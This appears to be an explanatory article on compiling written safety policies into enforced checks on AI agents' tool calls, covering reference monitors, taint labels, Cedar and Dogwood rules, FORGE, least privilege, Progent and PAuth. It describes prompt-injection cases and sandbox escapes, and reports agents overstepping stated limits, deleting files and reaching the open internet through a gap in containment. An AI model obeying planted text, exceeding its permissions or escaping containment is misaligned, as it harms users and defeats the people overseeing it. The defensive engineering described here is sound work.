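# Turning Natural-Language Safety Rules into Machine-Checkable Controls for AI Agents

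## From "be careful with this data" to a condition software can check

A machine-checkable control for an AI agent is a condition that a program can evaluate, from recorded facts, before the agent's next action takes effect. If the condition holds, the action runs; otherwise the program stops it. Organisations mostly write their rules for agents as ordinary sentences, such as "refunds need approval", "payroll files stay inside the company" and "be careful with customer data". Together, these sentences make up a written policy. A compiled rule is a rule from that policy that a person or a program has rewritten so that software can decide whether an action complies. Some rules lose almost nothing when rewritten this way, while others lose most of their content. People who build and study agents disagree about who or what should apply the rules.

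An agent is a language model that works in a loop and acts through software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model either writes a reply or requests a tool at each step, and the tool's output is added to the text the model reads before its next step. The request, known as a tool call, names a function and gives its arguments, as in send_email(to, body). The model only produces text; a surrounding program, the harness, reads the tool call and runs the function, so software can check the call before the function runs.

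Suppose a company gives its support agent three tools: read_record(customer), write_file(path, text) and send_email(to, body). An employee asks the agent to look into a billing complaint from customer 4417 and draft an answer. The agent's system prompt, the text the operator puts before every conversation, includes the sentence "Be careful with customer data."

### Why a rule in the prompt is a request

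Putting "be careful with this data" in the prompt makes some outputs likelier than others, but the harness does not check that sentence when the agent requests send_email. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. An agent can also break a rule by accident. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, from September 2026, describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder held 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point somewhere else on the machine. The clean-up followed them into the live files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, since deleted, but it describes an ordinary failure in which the limit was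 written as an instruction and no setting on the machine enforced it.

Whether a model follows a written rule also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants, telling them that state regulation required environmentally certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. Certified vendors cost nearly twice as much. When the rule was phrased as a command and the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

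Ten of those twelve were open-weight models, and the strongest systems do somewhat better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, gave four models 286 tasks whose limits were stated only in words, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, still overstepped in 10.5%. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The tasks put the agent under some pressure and left the forbidden action technically possible, so these rates don't describe everyday office work, but they do measure how often agents overstep stated limits that nothing enforces.

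Attackers can also use prompt injection, which is text planted in material that the agent reads, meant to make it act against its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. This works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them. The complaint from customer 4417 could contain a similar line asking the agent to send the customer file to an outside address.

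Such text is already on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's scans of public pages found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and that the security firm Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for any agent able to make payments. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches the goal. They also measure benign utility, the share of unattacked tasks that the agent completes, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every task. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A rate of 0.5% would be low for accidental errors,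 but it is poor protection against an attacker who can try a thousand times. David C advises putting the main effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

### Goals and rules

Such a safeguard cannot apply a rule as vague as "be careful with customer data". Hong and colleagues distinguish goals from verifiable rules. A goal states an aim without defining its key word, as in "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". An observer can tell from an agent's actions whether it followed a verifiable rule, such as one that bars an airline agent from cancelling a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it. A task-specific rule, such as one that requires an agent to ask permission before clicking the "Create group" button on a particular website, is equally checkable but applies to only one job. It can fit that job closely, though someone has to write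 a new rule for the next one.

When people write anything, they mostly write goals. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no rules at all and 19 gave only goals. Five had verifiable rules, two had task-specific ones, and the remaining five were unclear. Benchmarks reflect what researchers attend to, and company handbooks may be more exact. But open-ended words cause difficulty wherever they appear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that the meaning of "sensitive" in "do not share sensitive data" depends on context and that formal policy languages can't express it. Whoever turns the sentence into a control has to choose some part of it that software can check.

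### One instruction in five forms

The narrowest choice is a scope, which is the set of resources, operations and times within which an agent has authority. For the billing complaint, the scope could let the agent read record 4417 until the support session closes. A call to read_record(4418) would then fail, as would a call to read_record(4417) after the session closes. The software has to know which customer the session concerns and when it ends. It should take both facts from the ticketing system, because an injected instruction could change a customer number that the model supplies. The scope keeps the agent out of other customers' files, which is part of being careful, but it doesn't limit what the agent does with record 4417 after reading it.

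A permission lets a named party perform a named operation on a named resource. Here the company grants the support agent "read" on customer records and withholds "export". The check needs the caller's identity, the operation, the resource and a table of grants. It does not depend on which tools the model can see. Zhang (2026) insists in *Agent libOS* that listing a tool for the model does not authorize its use. The weakness of the check is that "export" in the table names only one function. If an agent reads a bank balance and types it into an email, it has exported the balance in every sense the customer cares about without calling that function.

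To turn "be careful with this data" into a condition software can check, the software needs some information about the data. A label is a mark on data that records how secret the data is or how far its source is trusted. The operator might label all customer records confidential and all incoming letters untrusted. In *Tether*, a Google DeepMind system (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), the operator writes patterns that match files to labels and sets a default for files that match no pattern. A label doesn't block anything unless another rule refers to it. Labels are also coarse, since one label on a whole record treats a postcode and a note about a bereavement alike. If the label stays only on the record, it doesn't cover a summary of that record.

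Taint covers the summary. A taint is a label that spreads to whatever is derived from the marked data, so a summary of a confidential record is itself confidential. Sistla and colleagues do this by keeping a label for the agent's working memory, the context, alongside the labels on files. If ⊔ stands for the stricter of two labels, so that public ⊔ confidential = confidential, the two central steps are:

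```
read x:    context  ←  context ⊔ label(x)
write x:   label(x) ←  label(x) ⊔ context
```

The context starts out labeled public. When the agent reads record 4417, the context becomes confidential, and so does draft.txt when the agent then writes to it. Copying one file directly to another also copies its label, but the context's label stays the same because the model never saw the contents. The software needs a full record of reads, writes and copies, but it doesn't need to understand the text, so even a draft that reads only "Thank you for your letter" becomes confidential. Designers accept this because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped a model's output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did.

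The remaining form turns these marks into a decision. An admission predicate is a true-or-false condition that must hold before a proposed action may run. For the support agent, the rule "no external send while the draft is tainted" becomes:

```
admit(send_email(to, body))  =  internal(to)  OR  label(body) = public
```

The software needs the label on the text and a list of the company's own addresses. It can allow a call and later deny an identical one. In the running example of Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then repeats the same upload command. Tether allows the upload before the copy and denies it afterwards.

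In Zhang's design, an operation runs only if the requesting process is live and holds a matching permission, the task's ceiling covers the operation, a fixed policy or a person approves it, the budget is sufficient, and the request goes through one of the system's defined operations. A person's approval therefore cannot make up for a missing permission. A separate predicate governs where labelled data may go.

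The email predicate is precise, but it is both too loose and too strict to capture "careful". It lets the agent send the whole record to a colleague who has no reason to see it, and it blocks the answer to customer 4417, who is outside the company and is asking about their own bill. The usual remedy for the second error is declassification, a deliberate, authorised lowering of a label so that data may go where it otherwise could not. In Zhang's system, a person can release one exact piece of content to one recipient. Each release works for one send, and the source keeps its label. Other parts of being careful, such as tact or leaving out a detail the customer would not want repeated, do not fit any of the five forms.

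### The reference monitor

All five forms need a reference monitor, a component outside the model that intercepts each action and allows or blocks it. Computer scientists usually credit the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. In the usual design, as Baracaldo describes it, an enforcement point intercepts each request and sends it to a decision point, which looks up the relevant policy and grants or denies the request. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. Keeping the policy in a separate store lets an organisation change a rule without rewriting the agent.

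*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. Each compiled rule contains a type (forbidden, or allowed only under a precondition), the tools it applies to, a predicate, and the policy sentence it came from. At run time, a single function, CHECK(tool, args, facts), returns either "allow", or "block" and the rule responsible. If a call is blocked, the agent receives that rule and its source sentence as an error message and can try another way.

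A monitor's guarantee depends on two assumptions. The older one is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the reference monitor before it affects the outside world. For the support agent, this means that send_email must be the only way to send data out. If write_file can save into a folder that a public website displays, the email rule protects very little. The other assumption is that the facts the monitor receives are true. The predicate above will allow a leak if someone forgot to label the record or if an outside address was added to the internal list. *NOMOS* addresses this second assumption by accepting facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, so the model cannot establish that a customer gave consent merely by asserting it. Neither assumption requires the model to behave well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats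 the model as an untrusted component throughout and bases its guarantees on the monitor, the policy and, where a system uses them, the labels.

### Who should apply the rule

There are five main views on how much of the policy the monitor should hold. The most direct approach is to compile as much of the text as possible into deterministic checks, which give the same answer to the same facts however persuasive the model or its attacker is. Advocates of least privilege would narrow the authority of each task, because an agent cannot misuse a record or tool it cannot reach. Advocates of information-flow control would label the data and control where it goes, since a useful agent has to read secrets and the damage occurs when they leak. Others would keep the rule in words and give it to a model judge, a language model that reads the rule and decides whether an action complies, because a word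 like "careful" covers cases that nobody listed in advance. Others would ask a person, who can know what the company meant and has the authority to make an exception.

Deployed systems combine several kinds of controls. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a model to assess proposed actions, applies permission rules, and offers an optional operating-system-level sandbox. It has also asked the user to approve many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains.

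## The case for compiling written rules into deterministic checks

People who favour compiled rules assume that nobody can guarantee how the model will behave. An operating system checks each request a program makes and refuses those it has no right to make, rather than trusting it to stay out of other users' files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this design to agents. The argument for the system's security should hold even if the model is confused, hijacked by injected text or carrying a backdoor from its training, and even if the company switches to another model.

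Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product that follows the same reasoning. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how AWS puts one layer of rules between the agent and its tools. The rules are checked when the harness is about to run a tool, and the agent can plan freely within them. AWS argues that the alternatives fall short. Fixing the agent's workflow in advance produces a conventional application with a chat window. Relying on people to approve the agent's steps takes away its autonomy and tires the approvers. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than a prompt, but auditors have to find them across many tools and services.

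This layer should give the same answer every time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to using a model as the judge because there is no exact specification of which actions it should allow after which events, so nobody can prove that it applies the policy. An attacker can also search for wording that gets past it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) planted text in an outside document that presented the theft of secret merger plans as a mandatory compliance audit. The model sent the plans to the attacker, although its prompt prohibited leaking data. Their monitor, FORGE, blocked the theft by checking where the email was going and what had influenced it, so the audit story did not affect the decision.

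Distrusting the model also means expecting it to attack the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents were running internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to pass messages between sandboxes and reach the open internet. With no outside attacker directing them, they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes the escape to a gap in the containment. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could still make outside requests on their behalf, so mediation was never complete. Critics instead take such incidents as a sign that capable models will escape any container. The paper's explanation accounts for this break-in, but it doesn't guarantee that engineers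 will find the next such gap before an agent does. The paper concedes that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services, and it recommends keeping the trusted part small.

### A refund rule in Cedar

AWS writes its rules in Cedar, a policy language it released as open source in May 2023. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), AWS engineers model the decision engine mathematically, prove safety and correctness properties of the model, and test that the working code matches it. AgentCore Policy applies Cedar to agents. A gateway intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates each request before allowing the call, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

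A Cedar rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and usually a condition. In AgentCore the action is a call to one tool, and the resource is the gateway through which the agent reaches it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* gives a refund rule that, with its long identifiers shortened, looks like this:

```
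permit (principal is User, action == process_refund, resource == refund_gateway)
when   { principal.role == "refund-agent"  &&  input.amount < 200 }
```

Suppose the agent working on customer 4417's billing complaint concludes that the company owes the customer $150 and requests process_refund with an amount of 150. The gateway reads the role from the signed token that authenticated the caller and the amount from the tool call. The role is "refund-agent" and 150 is less than 200, so the rule matches and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool.

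Now suppose a line hidden in the complaint causes the agent to attempt a $1,500 refund. The caller, tool and gateway are unchanged, but the amount is not under $200, so the rule does not match. No other rule permits the call, so the gateway refuses it. The gateway would also refuse a $5 refund if the caller lacked the refund role.

The model cannot change the role, because the role comes from the token. The model chooses the amount, but the gateway checks the same number that the refund tool will receive, so understating it would only produce a smaller refund.

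According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the Cedar engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, so it denies a request that matches no rules. With this default, if a company forgets to write a permit, the action is blocked and staff will probably complain, whereas the opposite default would let the action through unnoticed. Because forbid overrides permit, a security team can also block a stolen account with one rule. AWS gives an example that forbids every action by a named user, so nobody has to find and delete the user's existing permits.

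Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests. AWS notes that evaluation time grows only linearly in common cases, and that identical requests always get identical answers, regardless of the order in which the engine evaluates the rules. The gateway can also determine in advance which tools the rules would always deny, and it leaves those out of the list the model receives.

### Rules about what happened earlier

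An engine without memory cannot apply a rule about a sequence of actions. If the agent refunds $150 ten times, each call satisfies the refund rule, but the company loses $1,500 in total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists other rules about sequences, such as requiring approval before an action or forbidding contact with outsiders after the agent has accessed confidential data.

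Dogwood, which AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's earlier actions. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. The engine records one event when it authorises a request, another when the tool returns successfully, and an error event when a rule denies the request or the tool fails. Rules can refer to these events in a new "when temporal" clause. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval came back within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares.

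AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* works through further patterns, using a tool that transfers money:

| Rule in words | What the engine checks in the session's history | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer only to an account the agent has looked up | Whether a lookup in the past hour returned this account | A transfer to any other account fails |
| Each approval covers one transfer | Whether an approval came back in the past hour and no transfer has completed since | A second transfer fails until there is a new approval |
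| At most three transfers in five minutes | The number of requests, including the current one | The fourth transfer fails |
| Keep transfers below 3,000 in five minutes | The sum of the requested amounts, including the current one | After two transfers of 1,000, a third fails |
| Wait a minute between transfers | Whether a transfer completed in the past minute | An early repeat fails |

Whether such a rule works can depend on whether it counts requested or completed transfers. In an AWS example retold by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, all three go through because none has completed yet. If it adds up requests, the engine denies the third. But the one-minute wait has to use completed transfers, because otherwise the current transfer would match its own request and the engine would forbid transfers permanently.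 The approval rule in the table also uses completed transfers. By the logic of the $5,000 example, two transfers sent together after one approval would both pass, since neither had completed when the engine checked the other.

The history also has limits. It covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can restart the count by starting a new session. AWS warns that this kind of rate limit is not a security control against a determined caller. A company should therefore have ordinary code issue the identifier, so that the model can't set or change it. The longest time window is 24 hours, so a monthly limit on refunds has to be enforced elsewhere, perhaps in the refund tool.

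### One call through FORGE

A Dogwood rule can require that an approval came earlier in the session and that its details match the request. FORGE, which first circulated under the name PCAS, can also require that the approval led to the call. This matters when several agents work at once, because one agent's approval may appear in the log just before another agent's unrelated, unapproved call.

FORGE therefore keeps an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow runs from an event to any later event that may depend on it. Arrows connect each agent's events in order, each message to what its recipient does after reading it, and each tool call to its result. If no path connects two events, FORGE treats them as unrelated, whatever their timestamps. It can't observe which parts of the history influenced the model, so it draws an arrow to each new message from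 every message in the model's context.

Palumbo and colleagues describe surplus arrows as conservative, saying they can only cause extra blocking. This holds for rules that block an action because of a bad influence. But when a rule requires an approval, a surplus arrow could link the call to an approval for something else, so the rule's author has to make the rule check that the approval's details match the call.

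The monitor turns the graph into facts for the rules to use. Some describe events ("this is a tool call"), some describe dependencies ("this call depends on that message"), and some describe the organisation, such as a user's role or a file's classification. The rules themselves are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. This one denies a protected call that lacks approval:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
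```

The part after ":-" gives the conditions, and the comma means "and". Palumbo and colleagues tested a related requirement in a system of agents that search the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels for links between medicines and health outcomes. An agent needs a supervisor's approval before it queries the labels, and it must be working for a user with the right role. Without FORGE, the agents typically queried the labels straight away. Under the rule above, FORGE would handle such a call as follows:

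1. FORGE suspends the call and finds the message in which the agent requested it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event on which that message depends. Otherwise an approval from a moment ago could be missing.
3. It collects the facts. The tool and its arguments show that this is a protected call, the caller's verified credentials supply the user's identity and roles, and the graph supplies the events that led to the request.
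4. The engine applies the rules. Another rule defines HasApproval, for instance as a supervisor's confirmation among the events that led to the call. There is none here. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false, so "not HasApproval(a)" is true and Deny(a) follows.
5. FORGE blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then ask the supervisor for approval and try again.

On the second attempt, the approval is among the events that led to the call, so Deny(a) no longer follows. The call still needs an Allow rule or a default that lets it through. Like Cedar, FORGE lets a denial override any permission. But when no rule applies, Cedar always denies, while FORGE uses a default that the operator chooses. If an operator writes only prohibitions and sets the default to "allow", FORGE allows every action that nobody thought to prohibit.

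In the drug-label system, an approval covers only one session of an agent's work, and each new delegation needs a new approval. Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to a coding agent, which could not push code to a shared repository until security scans had run after its latest edits and covered them. A scan from before the last edit didn't count, even though it was in the log.

### Why Datalog always gives one answer

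The agent has to wait for the verdict, so an evaluation that never finished would leave it stuck. Datalog evaluation always ends because its rules can only relate things already in the database. With 100 events, there are at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible facts of the form "this event depends on that one". Evaluation stops when a round adds no new facts, which must happen eventually because the number of possible facts is finite.

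Negation could allow more than one result. If one rule allowed an action unless a second rule denied it, and the second denied it unless the first allowed it, either allowing or denying the action would satisfy both rules. FORGE uses stratified negation, a restricted form that excludes such circular rules. The engine derives all the HasApproval facts before it evaluates "not HasApproval", so only one result is possible. For a fixed set of rules, evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

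FORGE's rules can also call outside code, including classifiers. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar option, in which a rule uses a score from a content-safety or prompt-attack detector. The engine always treats the same score the same way, but the rule's decisions are only as predictable as the detector, and an attacker who can lower the score can change the decision.

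### An admission predicate with six parts

Zhang writes the six conditions that Agent libOS places on an operation as a conjunction, a statement that is true only if all of its parts are true:

```
OpAdmit(p, r)  ≡  live(p) ∧ cap(C, r) ∧ ceiling(M, r)
                  ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)
```

Here p is the running agent process, r is its request, C is the set of permissions it holds, M is the limit on its current task, and ∧ means "and". For a $150 refund, `cap` requires the agent to have permission for refunds, `ceiling` requires its current task to include refunds, and `primitive` requires the request to go through the operation that touches the payment system.

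If a manager approves a refund but the agent's task was only to draft a letter, the ceiling condition is false, so the whole predicate is false and the refund doesn't run. Money left in the budget doesn't authorise spending it either.

The ceiling restricts the agent only if the operator has written one for the task or the process has inherited one. Otherwise, that part of the formula does not limit broad permissions. The design also calls for a second check, just before the operation runs, of anything that may have changed, because a permission can expire while a request waits for approval. Zhang reports one exception to the full set of checks, a read-only inspection of a Git repository that runs before ordinary authorisation.

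### When the rule itself is wrong

The main objection to compiled rules is that an engine enforces its operators' mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues accept that FORGE will let through any unsafe action that the policy permits, and that it can't supply a condition missing from the policy. In a small example from AWS's documentation, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it requires an amount below 500. An engine applying that rule would always refuse a refund of exactly $500. The harm here is slight, but an engine would also enforce a limit mistyped as 5,000. Even perfect enforcement doesn't ensure that a rule matches its source sentence.

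Supporters reply that people can at least read, analyse and test such rules. AWS says an auditor without technical training can follow a rule that gives platinum customers a discount on orders of 50 or more, except on limited-edition or seasonal goods. But AWS's own example of a revised rule is easy to misread. The original rule blocked the discount on limited-edition products, while the revision blocks it only if the order also exceeds 200 units. The extra condition looks stricter but narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule would have blocked.

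AWS's analysis tool catches this change. It turns rules into mathematical formulas, compares the old set with the new one, and reports which actions have become easier to perform. It also finds rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, and rules that always apply, such as one that accepts quantities of at least 100 or below 100. It also reports when a forbid leaves a permit with no effect, as when a permit allows gold customers refunds under $100 but a forbid blocks their refunds under $500. Before enforcing a rule, a company can run it on real traffic in a mode that only logs what the gateway would have decided, and check the log for unexpected decisions.

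*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that operators can tighten explicit rules without losing earlier protections. If the engine works correctly and a change only narrows the set of permitted actions, everything blocked before stays blocked. Adding a forbid rule in Cedar or another required condition to Zhang's formula has this effect. Adding a sentence to a prompt doesn't guarantee it, because the new sentence may change how the model interprets the rest of the prompt.

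None of these analyses would flag the $500 mistake. The faulty rule applies in some cases but not all, and it conflicts with no other rule, so finding the error takes a person comparing the rule with the requirement, or a test with a refund of exactly $500. Rules about sequences are even harder to verify. FORGE's offline checks can be incomplete when rules refer to themselves, as rules that trace influence through many events do. Dogwood's temporal conditions don't support Cedar's analysis, and InfoQ reports that AWS built a separate language for this reason. A company that adds a running total to its refund rule therefore has to test whole sessions, including ones where several refunds arrive at once.

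## The case for giving each task only the authority it needs

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines least privilege as giving a component, user or process only the permissions it needs for its intended task. An agent drafting a reply to customer 4417, for example, would get access only to record 4417 and a drafts folder. Because the agent could not issue refunds, a mistyped refund limit would do no harm, and its operators would not have to foresee each way of misusing the refund tool and write a rule against it.

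Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May.

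In one of its invented scenarios, a company saves trouble by giving a procurement agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and by reviewing those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

### Whose authority the agent uses

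Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority uses it on behalf of someone who has less. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere in the file system. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, even though the user has no right to delete them.

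One remedy is to let the agent do only what both its own grant and its user's rights allow:

```
rights in force  =  rights(agent) ∩ rights(user)
```

The sign ∩ stands for the overlap of two sets. The patching agent may delete logs but this user may not, so the deletion falls outside the overlap. Similarly, a finance director cannot make a drafting agent move money, because the agent lacks that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a chain from the human user through the operator, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tools. In a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes down this chain.

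The overlap between the user's and the agent's permissions gives little protection against prompt injection when the user is allowed to do what the attacker wants. If both the support employee and the agent may issue refunds, an instruction hidden in the complaint can still trigger one. Surapani and colleagues treat this as another confused deputy, in which the agent acts on text from a tool with the authority of the person who set the task. Preventing this requires also limiting the agent's authority to what the task needs.

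### Why fixed scopes fit agents badly

Many web services use OAuth to limit delegated access. This standard lets a user authorise one application to act on an account at another service without sharing the password. The user approves scopes, such as "read profile" or "make transfers", and the application receives a token valid for those scopes. An OAuth scope usually covers a type of operation without restricting its arguments.

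*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes always give agents too much authority. A user who wants to send $100 to Bob has to grant the transfer scope, and the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient. A hijacked agent could use the same token to send a different sum to a stranger. Narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to 500", multiply quickly because each combination of account, recipient and amount needs its own. They also can't express "a quarter of my Citi balance", because the amount isn't known until the agent looks up the balance.

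OAuth has extensions that help with parts of the problem. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists three. Resource indicators restrict a token to a particular service, token exchange represents delegation from one party to another, and Rich Authorization Requests carry structured details of what the user is authorising, such as the amount and recipient. But Sharma and colleagues object that each call then needs its own approval, and that people who face many such requests switch on automatic approval.

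*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that an Android developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent, however, receives its task only when the user makes a request, and the task may change as the agent works. Permissions broad enough for every possible request would protect very little, but permissions limited to the billing complaint would block the next task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes converting plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can review and audit.

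### Deriving permissions from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. The policy-writing model receives the request, the tool documentation and whatever context the developer has marked as trusted. It never receives the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't influence the policy.

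In their example, Alice asks the agent to read her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The trusted context includes her username and a list of email addresses. The resulting policy allows send_email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids delete_email. Each rule comes with a plain-English reason that a person can check. The rules are sensible but imperfect, since the policy would block a reply with the subject "Server down" even if the original email was urgent.

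Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, using the now dated Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletions, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. The researchers also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because the tests used only one planted email and a small set of handmade tasks, they show that the idea can work but give little evidence of how often it would.

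Keeping untrusted text from the policy writer also withholds useful information. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the policy writer can't determine which tools the agent needs without the email's contents.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the policy change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. A language model then proposes rules that let the agent read emails, look up the account name and post a message. Once the lookup returns "alice", the model proposes limiting posts to that account. But one of the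 recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which might lead the model to propose a rule allowing send_email.

Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one before applying it. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows and P′ is the proposed replacement, the test is:

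```
if A(P′) ⊆ A(P):   apply P′ automatically     (a narrowing)
otherwise:         ask for approval first     (an expansion)
```

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Limiting Slack posts to "alice" passes this test, so the change takes effect immediately. Adding send_email fails it and has to wait for approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It can't protect a user who approves the attacker's rule.

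On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the result measures how well the model chose the rules without help from human review. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was small. On ASB, another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as text that steers a shopping agent towards one seller's product.

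Sharma and colleagues move the check to the service that performs the operation. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the request and the services involved receive it. A language model at each service translates the text into the call that the service should expect. For a request to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase would expect something like:

```
Chase.transfer(from: me, to: Citi, amount: Citi.getBalance(me) / 4)
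```

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to Citi. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user. The researchers tested 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount. When the requests spelled out every value, all 100 tasks ran without further approval, and all 634 altered calls prompted a question to the user. With the tasks' original wording, only 71 ran without a question. The other 29 were vague or referred the agent to a file for a missing value.

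### When the request leaves out the recipient

People often leave out such values. Someone who says "pay the bill" expects the agent to find the account number on the bill. *NOMOS* shows the effect of such omissions by comparing Progent, which takes its permissions from the user's request, with the paper's own system, which compiles its rules from a written policy document. The experiment used the same attacks on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks for both systems, with the same open-weight model as the agent.

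| System | Source of authority | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | The user's request | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | The written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Progent let 16 of 288 attacks succeed. Twelve of them came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the other four came from refund tasks in which the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history. A policy derived from "pay the bill" can allow a payment but can't specify the recipient, because the request doesn't contain the account number. Writing the policy after the agent has read the bill doesn't solve this, because an attacker who can add text to the bill can include an account number.

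The written policy allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. The attacker's account meets neither condition, so NOMOS blocks the payment however the user phrased the request. But in one of the two bill tasks, the legitimate account number also appears only in the bill. NOMOS blocks that payment too, so it prevents the theft but leaves the bill unpaid. The policy also permits injected payments to recipients already in the history, and the agent sent such payments in 8 of the 288 attacked runs.

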